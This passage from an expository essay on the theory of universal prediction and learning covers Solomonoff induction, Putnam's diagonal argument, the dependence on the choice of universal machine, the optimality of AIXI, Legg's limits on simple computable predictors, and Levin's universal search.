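When the rewards can also depend on the learner's past actions, Blanchard and colleagues characterize exactly which processes are learnable. Their learner succeeds on any of these processes if it is given a rate that describes how repeated contexts build up in the process. Without that rate, no single learner succeeds on all of them, even though each is learnable.

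### Speed, cost and knowing when learning has finished

An optimistically universal learner need not be fast. In the process on which the nearest-neighbour rule fails, the k-th burst begins after roughly k(1 + ln k) items, so a learner that makes three mistakes per burst has an error rate of about 3/(1 + ln k). This rate falls below 10 percent only after more than 100 trillion items. The learner still satisfies the definition because its error rate tends to zero.

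The definition also places no limit on computation. Hanneke allows learners that no program can implement. 2C1NN is easy to program, but its store keeps growing because it deletes at most one item for every two it adds. A direct implementation compares each new item with everything in the store.

The learner also gives no sign that it has finished learning. In *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Kim and Kang (2026) argue that a machine should count as having learned a probability only if its estimate converges to the true value and the machine can derive this fact from the recorded data, without a general assumption about how the data arise. The optimist's assumption would not meet this standard, since no finite record can establish it. But the standard is very strict. Kim and Kang also reject guarantees that assume independent draws, which excludes most of learning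 theory, and their example of something learnable is the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised collection of text.

Learnability in Hanneke's sense leaves out some very easy problems. Suppose the items are the positions 1, 2, 3, ... and the labels alternate between 0 and 1. From the second position onwards, 2C1NN copies the previous label and is wrong every time. This is consistent with Blanchard's theorem, because some labellings of these positions are unpredictable, so the process does not count as learnable. To include the alternating sequence, a definition has to restrict the labels instead of the items, for example to sequences that a program can produce.

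## A formula for an ideal predictor

A very short program can produce the alternating labels that defeat 2C1NN. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a formula for predicting the output of any source that a program can describe. If solving machine learning means writing down the ideal learner, whether or not a computer can run it, Solomonoff has a good claim to have solved the prediction of bit sequences.

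### Mixing every computable source

A source is computable if some program can take any finite string of bits and calculate, to any accuracy, the probability that the source's output begins with that string. For a fair coin, the program returns 1/64 for every six-bit string. For the alternating source, it returns 1 for 010101 and 0 for every other six-bit string. Like programs, the computable sources can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

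Give each source i a positive weight w(i), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. If μᵢ(x) is the probability that source i's output begins with the string x, the mixture of all the sources gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

A source's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A source with complexity L gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so simple sources start with more weight than complicated ones, but every computable source has some. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

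The table shows the calculation after the bits 010101, with only three sources and made-up description lengths.

| Source | Description | Weight | Probability of 010101 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 16/128 |
| Alternate for six bits, then only ones | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 2/128 |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/128 |

The first source predicts 0, the second predicts 1, and the coin gives each a probability of ½, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of (16 + ½)/19, or about 87 percent. If the next bit is 0, the second source drops out, and the mixture then gives 1 a probability of over 98 percent. After each bit, the learner multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave to the bit and rescales the weights, without ever picking a single source.

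### The cost of not knowing the source

The main guarantee for the mixture takes two lines to prove. Multiplying the probabilities that a predictor gave to each successive bit gives its probability for the whole string, so its total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of that probability. The mixture's probability is a sum with no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing signs gives

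−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss from predicting with source i from the start. The difference, called the regret, is therefore at most −log₂ w(i) for strings of any length.

For a source with a 100-bit description, the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the total regret is at most 100 bits. Someone who knows that a coin gives 1 with probability 0.7 still loses about 881,000 bits over a million flips, because the flips are random. If the coin has a 100-bit description, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more, or 0.0001 bits per flip.

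If a 100-bit program generates the sequence deterministically, that program's predictions have zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

For random sources, Solomonoff discovered a bound on the total error in the predicted probabilities. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) give a version of it in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*. They measure the error of one prediction by adding (√p − √q)² over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability and q the predicted one. If the source is in the mixture with weight w, the expected total of these errors over all time is at most ln(1/w), which is about 69 for a 100-bit description. When the true probability of a 1 is 0.5 and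 the predictor gives 0.9, the error is 0.21, so on average a predictor can make at most about 330 errors of that size. Legg and colleagues compare the bound to the number of bits a teacher would need to tell the learner the truth.

If the learner always follows the single source with the highest current weight, rather than averaging over sources, the corresponding bound rises to 21/w, which is about 3 × 10³¹ for a 100-bit description. In some examples the error does grow in proportion to 1/w, although in many important cases it is much smaller.

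The regret bound is the same for every sequence, but it depends on the length of the source's shortest description, which can be arbitrarily long. If that description has a billion bits, the bound isn't useful for the first billion predictions, since guessing with a fair coin would also lose a billion bits.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter distinguishes two properties that the mixture has. A predictor is universally reliable if, on every computable source, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. It is universally optimal if, on any data, its total loss exceeds that of each predictor in a given pool by at most a constant, which may depend on the predictor it is compared with. Here the pool contains all computable predictors.

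Reliability rests on an assumption about the world, that a computable source produces the data. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature, as far as he knew, did not share statisticians' computational limits. Optimality assumes only that the rival predictors are computable, which is easier to defend because people can only use methods that they or their machines can carry out. The reliability guarantee does not cover an incomputable sequence, such as the one whose n-th bit records whether program n eventually stops. The mixture may predict such a sequence badly, but no computable predictor can do better by more than a constant. This argument has the same form as Reichenbach's defence of induction, but it covers far more rivals than Schurz's finite panel.

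Optimality does not guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth whenever a rival's do. Suppose that, from the second bit onwards, a rival gives the actual t-th bit a probability of 1 − 1/t. Its predictions converge, but its total loss after n bits is log₂ n, which grows without limit. Another predictor could stay within a constant of this total and still make a bad prediction each time the sequence doubles in length.

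### Putnam's diagonal argument

No program can compute the mixture, and a better design would not solve this, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof of this in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction.

Like the proof for learners that predict definite bits, a simple version of this proof contradicts each prediction. If the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The table shows this for a well-known rule that gives 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits, k of which were ones.

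| Bits so far | Predicted probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The construction produces the alternating sequence, which this rule never learns. For a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of one half, it produces only zeros.

As before, the sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never assigns the actual bit a probability above one half, so it is not universally reliable. It also loses at least one bit per prediction, while a predictor that computes the sequence loses nothing, so it is not universally optimal either. Modifying the predictor to handle alternating sequences would fix this one failure, but the improved predictor would have its own diagonal sequence.

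The result also undermines the argument for optimality. In that argument, only computable predictors counted as rivals because nobody could use any others, but the mixture isn't computable, so nobody can use it either.

### Levin's larger class

Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, gave Solomonoff's ideas a rigorous form that seemed to avoid the diagonal argument. His method resembles one used for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every computable function that has a value for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, yet it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes run forever, because fₙ(n) may then have no value. A program can produce this longer list, and a universal machine can run every program on it.

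Levin treated sources in the same way. Suppose a universal machine takes coin flips as its program and prints bits one at a time, which it cannot erase. The probability λ(x) that its output begins with x is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every input p that makes the machine print x and has no shorter beginning that does so, where |p| is the length of p. λ is equivalent to a mixture over a larger class of sources, with suitable computable weights.

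Some inputs make the machine print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so λ(x0) and λ(x1) can add up to less than λ(x). This makes λ a semi-measure rather than a probability measure. A program can approximate λ(x) from below by running more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding the contribution of each one that prints x. The estimate never falls and tends to λ(x), but the program cannot in general determine how far the estimate is from λ(x). A quantity that a program can approximate in this way is called semi-computable.

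A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and λ is one of them. Unlike the mixture of computable sources, λ does nearly as well as every member of its own class.

The flaw is that the predictions are ratios, λ(x1)/λ(x). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter first proved that the predictions are not semi-computable in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), and Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof.

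Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions from below, so that it would eventually confirm any probability above one half. Build a sequence by writing ones until the program confirms that the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half for the next bit. This must eventually happen, because the sequence of all ones is computable and the predictor is universally reliable. Then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. A program can produce this sequence, yet the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half just before each of infinitely many zeros. Its predictions therefore never converge, which contradicts its reliability.

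The predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to them, but each estimate isn't guaranteed to be better than the last. Allowing all limit-computable predictors into the pool doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument also works against that pool if the argument's construction can consult an oracle that reveals which programs stop. Sterkenburg (2018) concludes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam was right.

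Limit-computability is also of little use to a forecaster, who has to stop refining each estimate before the next bit arrives. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies. If no program can make this decision, the forecaster is still using an incomputable method.

Semi-measures can also miss patterns that cover only part of the data, such as a source whose every second bit is 0 while the rest follow no pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff's semi-measure can fail to learn even simple regularities like this. If the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor learns every computable pattern in part of a sequence, but it is still only limit-computable. The plain mixture is enough if the only goal is reliability on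 computable sources, and it is already a proper probability measure.

### Is an incomputable ideal a solution?

In 2006, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that sequence prediction "could well be considered solved" if Solomonoff's model were computable. Legg then proved limits on what computable predictors can do. Leike and Hutter went slightly further and wrote that Solomonoff's theory arguably solves the problem of induction.

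Langford's blog carried a longer defence of incomputable ideals in a guest post, *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*. Its author is evidently Marcus Hutter, since a reply calls him Marcus and he explains there how he chose the environments for AIXI, his extension of Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter wanted researchers to separate the question of what an intelligent system should do from the question of how to compute it efficiently. His main example was minimax, the rule that a player should choose the move with the best outcome against perfect play. Nobody can calculate it in full for chess, but most practical game programs approximate it. He also pointed out that people define prime numbers without giving a fast algorithm for finding them, and that physicists discovered their fundamental theories without worrying much about how hard they would be to compute.

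One commenter objected that an approximation to Hutter's ideal could fall short of it by an arbitrary and uncontrolled amount. Hutter replied that the same is true of a chess program that examines only some of the possible moves, and that such programs work well. The commenter accepted that approximating an ideal can be useful but doubted that it is the best approach. The commenter thought researchers could instead choose a realistic set of rivals that a feasible algorithm can compete with, without having to consider the larger set.

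Hutter is right that a definition can be valuable before anyone can compute it, but chess is a favourable example. The rules of chess fix one correct value for each position, and a program could find it given enough time. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions, however long it runs, and the predictions depend on the choice of universal machine.

### The choice of universal machine

A universal machine is in effect a programming language, and the shortest description of a source depends on the language. The invariance theorem says that changing machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most the length of a translator, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other. If the translator has 1,000 bits, a source with a 100-bit description on one machine has a description of at most 1,100 bits on the other. This constant is negligible for very long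 sequences, but it has no upper limit across all pairs of machines, so for any fixed amount of data it can be large enough to matter.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses the example of ten zeros in a row. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to another zero. In a contrived language whose basic operations include "ten zeros, then ones", the second program can be shorter, and the predictor may assign a higher probability to a one. The formula gives no reason to prefer the ordinary language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before some date and blue otherwise.

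For the same reason, Sterkenburg doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The mixture is universally reliable because it gives every computable source some weight, and the proof works for any positive weights. A source's simplicity affects the size of its regret bound, but how simple a source is depends on the language used to describe it.

This also affects Hutter's idea of approximating the ideal. A natural way to do so is to limit how long each program may run and raise the limit as computers improve. Sterkenburg points out that every computable method is already an approximation in this sense, because one can choose a universal machine on which that method is the only program that runs within the time limit. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method. It also doesn't help in choosing between approximations,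 because the ideal's special virtue is universal reliability, which all computable approximations lack by Putnam's argument.

Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to recent work on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to represent functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and they suggested a link to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be significant but considers the link unhelpful. In his view, researchers need to explain why this bias suits the data that people train networks on.

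A defender of the formula may well be right that some languages are more natural than others, and that approximations in a natural language are the ones worth building. This defense requires an argument about which bias suits the world, and the formula was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction have standard answers to both objections. They reply that the choice of machine, which critics call arbitrary, stops mattering in the long run. After rescaling, any two of these predictors agree on which events have probability zero, so, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, their predictions converge with probability 1. Defenders also say that although the predictor is incomputable, people can use a computable approximation.

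Neth argues that the two answers do not work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If another approximation gives that sequence a positive probability, the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Suppose one approximation treats all bits as flips of a fair coin, while another gives half its weight to the coin and half to the sequence of all zeros. If the data are all zeros, the first keeps giving the next 0 a probability of one half, while the second gives it more than 99.9 percent after only ten zeros. More data never makes their predictions agree. The first gives probability 0 to the zeros continuing forever, while the second gives this a probability that approaches 1.

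If we accepted only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's formula was meant to avoid. The dilemma is convincing against anyone who wants a usable method without arbitrary choices. It does not affect someone who claims only that the incomputable predictor is the correct ideal, though they must still accept that the choice of machine matters for any finite amount of data.

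### AIXI and the problem of action

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's formula from prediction to action. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is now a source whose output depends on the agent's actions. AIXI forms a weighted mixture of all semi-computable environments and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards under that mixture, with later rewards counting for less. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) presented AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete mathematical theory of rational intelligence.

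In one sense AIXI is optimal by definition. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over the environments with these weights, although other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter proposed the same weighted average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score. But the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, which leaves open how much this optimality means.

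*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI's optimality can mean very little. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always taking the same action. It then adds an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward forever after a single departure from it. This environment gets a weight of ½, and the ordinary mixture gets a weight of 0.05. Every environment still has positive weight, so this is a legitimate version of AIXI.

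While AIXI follows the policy, the two components make identical predictions, so the evidence never changes their relative weights of 10 to 1. If AIXI departs from the policy, it gets no reward in the first component and at most 1 in the second, so the expected value of departing is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.1. With more extreme weights, AIXI can imitate any computable policy as closely as desired. Its intelligence, measured relative to another machine, can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

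Solomonoff's predictor does not have this problem, because it receives the next bit whatever it predicts, and the evidence gradually corrects bad weights. AIXI gets evidence only about the actions it takes, so no invariance theorem can guarantee that it will recover from a bad choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to that choice.

Other definitions of optimality don't average over environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are possible. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must act differently at some point, and another environment rewards only the first policy's choice at that point. Leike's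 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the result to policies that choose actions at random.

A third approach is to test whether the agent eventually behaves as well as someone who knew the environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of this criterion for deterministic computable environments. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible tends to zero. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over time must tend to zero, which lets the agent explore forever at a decreasing rate.

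They prove that no agent meets the strong standard if the rule for discounting later rewards is computable. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down", because each one loses too much reward. Now suppose that in a second environment a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on every later "down". The agent sees the same rewards in both environments until it makes such a run, so it never makes one. Its future reward is worth at most ½, although at least ¾ is available.

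Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments, including random ones. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that does meet the weak standard in deterministic environments, by adding occasional bursts of exploration to a design like AIXI. Their agent works when the value of a reward shrinks by a fixed factor per step. If a reward at step k is instead worth 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes an agent look further ahead as time passes, no agent meets even the weak standard. No computable agent ever meets it, because an environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent chooses.

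Even under the strong standard, an agent that falls into a trap it cannot escape counts as optimal from then on, because no agent in its position could do better.

Researchers have since found more agents with long-run guarantees. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were the true one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling the environment. In the long run, AIQI performs within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that it gives the truth some weight among its hypotheses.

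AIXI is also harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within a small margin of the highest expected reward is. Programmers have built much cruder approximations. Hutter describes one from 2011 that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It shows that the formula can inspire working software, but its success on a few small games is evidence about the program's own bias, not about the ideal. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the computation brute-force approximations need for each further equal gain in intelligence grows very rapidly.

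## Whether a simple computable predictor can be powerful

Solomonoff's predictor has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but no program can compute it. A short program that always finishes and still learns a very wide range of sequences might be enough for a usable theory. In 2006 Legg concluded that no such program exists. His proofs are only a few lines long, but the conclusion depends heavily on which sequences the predictor has to learn.

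### What the predictor has to do

A predictor here is a computable learner that predicts each bit as a definite 0 or 1. A predictor p learns to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃... if it makes no errors after some point, meaning that there is a number m such that p(x₁...xₖ) = xₖ₊₁ for every k ≥ m. Belot also uses this criterion and attributes it to the computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš. The number m can differ between sequences, and the user may never find out what it is. Legg also allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so any limit on these predictors applies to realistic ones too.

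Complexity, written K, means Kolmogorov complexity. For a predictor, this is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever.

Legg's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, gives a less trivial example, one short predictor that works for every sequence that eventually repeats. It goes through pairs of whole numbers (*a*, *b*) in a fixed order and checks whether the data after the first *a* bits are a repeating block of *b* bits. At the first match, it predicts that the block will keep repeating. The predictor can read the block from the data, so it stays short even if the block is a million random bits long.

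The diagonal argument rules out a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, so Legg aimed for one that learns every sequence up to a given complexity.

### Learning every simple sequence

Let Cₙ be the set of computable sequences with complexity at most n. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or less, so a predictor could run them all and follow one that matches the data. But some of these programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, and no general method can identify them. A predictor that waits for such a program never returns an answer. If it stops waiting too soon, it may miss a slow program that would have printed the right bit.

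Legg solves this by building into the predictor the number h of the programs that print infinitely many bits. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the k bits seen so far, and predicts that program's next bit.

Suppose there are only four programs. A prints 010101... forever, B prints zeros forever, C prints 0100 and then nothing more, and D stops at once. Two programs print forever, so h is 2. The data come from A. After the bits 010, the predictor waits until two programs have printed four bits. If B and C do so first, it follows C and wrongly predicts 0. After 0101, only A and B can ever print a fifth bit, so it waits for both and correctly follows A. In general, only the h programs that print forever can produce very long outputs, and enough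 data will distinguish the correct sequence from the others, so the errors stop.

Writing h down takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so some predictor for Cₙ has a complexity only slightly greater than n.

### Why a much shorter predictor is impossible

Legg's lower bound shows that this construction is close to the best possible:

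1. For any predictor p, let ω be the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's prediction.
2. A program can print ω by running p and flipping each answer, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is a constant that does not depend on p.
3. If p learns every sequence in Cₙ, then ω is not in Cₙ, because p gets every bit of ω wrong. Hence K(ω) > n.
4. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

A similar argument works for computing time. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a program can print ω about as fast as p makes predictions. A predictor that learns every sequence computable within some time limit must therefore sometimes take longer than roughly that limit.

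Some individual sequences in Cₙ also have no short predictor, which the lower bound alone doesn't show. Legg proves that for every n, there is a sequence with complexity at most slightly above n that no predictor shorter than about n bits can learn. The proof combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one that always copies whichever has made the fewest errors so far. This combined predictor also needs about n bits of built-in information, because it has to contain the number of valid predictors. The sequence is chosen to contradict the combined predictor at every step, so each new bit adds an error to the predictor that had the fewest. Since there are finitely many predictors, all their error counts grow forever. A predictor can't get the information it needs to learn this sequence by observing it, as it can with the contents of a repeating block.

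A more complex predictor is not necessarily more powerful. In the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about a parallel theorem on programs that decide whether other programs stop. Adding random bits to such a program makes it more complex but no more capable.

The theorem applies to the learner before any data arrive, so it also doesn't imply that a capable neural network needs billions of parameters. A short training program can produce an enormous network from a large dataset.

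### A limit on proof

Legg's strongest result limits which predictors can be proved powerful. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ. Legg proved that for any consistent formal system able to express statements of the form "p is in Pₙ", there is a number m such that the system proves none of these statements when n is greater than m, even though infinitely many of them are true for each n.

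The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any n, one can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some predictor is in Pₙ, then prints that predictor. The program consists of a fixed part, which describes the system and checks proofs, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the predictor it found would therefore have complexity at most a constant plus a term that grows like log n. But every predictor in Pₙ has complexity at least n − c. For large n these bounds contradict each other, so the search never succeeds and no such proof exists.

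(The 2006 paper prints the inequality for the search program the wrong way round, an error that Legg corrected in the thesis.)

Suppose the fixed part takes 900 bits. Adding the number 1,000 takes about 18 more, so a successful search would give a 918-bit description of a predictor that needs at least 1,000 bits, ignoring the constant c. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable systems, but gives no calculation. The estimate is plausible because m depends mainly on how short a description of the axioms and a proof checker can be. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, so the limit would apply even to sequences that quite short programs produce.

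The counting construction proves that suitable predictors exist for every n, which the theorem allows, but it does not give the value of h. Someone who had the right value could write down the whole predictor, but for large n could not prove that it works.

### Whether experiments would do better

Legg inferred that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. However, the incompleteness theorem gives little reason to expect more from experiments than from theorems, so Legg's inference lends little support to Langford's view that an empirical approach could succeed where theorems cannot.

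Success means making no errors after some point, so no finite test can show whether a predictor is in Pₙ. Neither a million errors nor a million correct predictions would settle whether it will make errors later. Trial and error would not find h either, because for n = 1,000 there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates and no test could confirm the right one. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a light in the sky flashes the correct answers to questions about which programs stop, but people watching could not know the answers were correct unless they already trusted the light.

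Legg also argues less formally that very complex algorithms are hard to analyse, so researchers will have to rely on experiments. This argument is more persuasive, but it concerns human limits and does not need the incompleteness theorem. Legg and colleagues later summarised the results by saying there is no hope for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data, a conclusion that follows from the diagonal argument alone.

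### The sequences behind the limits

Legg also showed that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the n-th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. After n bits of data, this predictor runs every program at most n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and match the data, takes the first of them in a fixed order, and predicts the next bit that program printed.

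The correct program eventually appears among them. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and each one that prints forever either prints the same sequence or eventually contradicts the data. Programs that stop printing are ruled out once the data are longer than their output. With the time limit, the predictor doesn't need h, because it no longer has to decide which programs will print forever.

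The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore extremely hard to compute. Every program that prints such a sequence takes at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the n-th bit for infinitely many values of n, which can differ between programs. For n = 300, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A much looser limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, adds only a few bits to the predictor. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) states the general result that, for any class of sequences with a computable limit on time or memory, one predictor is enough for the whole class.

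A computable predictor can learn every sequence in a class exactly when the class fits inside a list that a program can produce, where every sequence on the list has a value at every position. *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey by Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), uses the name NUM for classes of functions that fit inside such a list. The predictor can learn the sequences by following the first one on the list that matches the data so far. Conversely, the sequences that a given computable predictor learns all appear on the list of every finite string continued by the predictor's own predictions. A program can list the sequences computable within a given time limit by cutting off any program that runs too long. No such list contains all the computable sequences. Cₙ has a list because it is finite, but a program that produces it needs about n bits of information.

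Whether Legg's result rules out an elegant theory of prediction depends on whether the definition should include sequences that nobody could compute in practice. The main argument for including them is that "every computable sequence" is a natural class, while any particular time limit is arbitrary. But a learner only has to deal with data that something in the world produces. If a source emits bits at a steady rate and a computer can simulate it with at most exponential slowdown, its output falls within one of these time limits. Legg notes that no known law of physics is incomputable, and that quantum computers are faster for some problems but cannot compute anything that ordinary computers cannot. It therefore seems reasonable to leave out the hard sequences, in which case a short computable predictor can be proved powerful in half a page.

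### Why limiting only the sequences is too easy

Legg considered this change of definition and rejected it because it makes the problem trivial. Limiting the memory of the program that prints the sequence also makes the problem trivial. A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually return to an earlier state, so its output eventually repeats, and the short predictor for repeating sequences is enough to predict it.

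The problem is trivial only because the definition ignores how much computation the predictor uses and how many errors it makes. To predict the 101st bit, Legg's predictor runs about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Once the correct program is among the candidates, each error eliminates one of the programs ahead of it, and a 100-bit program can have up to about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs ahead of it. Legg suggested limiting both the sequences and the predictor, and asking how quickly the predictor learns, but he expected this to make the analysis much harder. The predictor would need a somewhat higher time limit than the sequences it has to learn, by the timed version of the diagonal argument.

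The requirement that a predictor eventually stop making errors is also unrealistic for noisy data. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) points out that a computable predictor can make finitely many errors only on a computable sequence, because after the last error its predictions reproduce the sequence. On the flips of a biased coin, any predictor has probability zero of meeting the requirement.

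Leshem instead constructs a predictor that competes with every primitive recursive forecaster on every sequence, computable or not. In a primitive recursive program, the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts, so the program always finishes. These programs include nearly every forecasting method in use, although some of them are extremely slow. The predictor weights the forecasters by their records, much as Schurz's strategy does, but adds them to the average one at a time because there are infinitely many. After N bits, its expected number of errors exceeds that of forecaster number e by at most 2ᵉ + C√N(1 + ln(e + 2)), where C is a constant, so the excess per bit tends to zero. No computable predictor has a lower long-run error rate than this one on typical outputs of a computable source that is stationary and ergodic (roughly, one whose long-run averages are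 the same on almost every run).

This predictor has a short definition and a complete proof, so elegance, computability and great generality are compatible if the class of rivals is chosen well. It is still far from practical. Forecaster number 50 joins the average only after about 10¹⁵ bits, and the predictor is not primitive recursive, because the diagonal argument would apply to it if it were.

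None of these results settles whether an efficient general learner could be simple. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) observe that ideal learners fit in 100 lines of code with infinite computing power, but this does not show whether general learners that run on real hardware can be simple too. They thought the evidence weakly favoured simplicity, partly because complex learning evolved separately in animals as different as octopuses, crows and primates. By 2008 Legg was also more hopeful than the earlier theorems might suggest. He wrote that researchers should aim to efficiently predict sequences that have limited computational requirements, although nobody knew how best to define that class. He thought someone might first discover an elegant algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequences efficiently, and the sequences it handles well would then define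 the class.

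## Doing as well as any other algorithm

A definition can also specify the rival algorithms instead of the class of problems. Machine learning would then be solved once someone wrote down an explicit algorithm that no rival beats by more than a fixed factor in the long run. Leonid Levin published an algorithm of this kind in 1973, and Preetum Nakkiran turned it into a learning algorithm in 2021. Both take only a few lines to describe, but their guarantees apply only after a very long time.

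### Levin's universal search

Suppose someone has two algorithms for a problem and doesn't know which is faster. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, suggests running both in parallel and stopping when either gives the answer. Each runs at half speed, so this takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone.

Levin extended the idea to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot get equal shares of the computing time. Instead, a program with l bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ. Most programs print nonsense or nothing, so the search checks every output and stops only when one is correct. The method therefore suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where checking an answer only requires multiplying the proposed factors.

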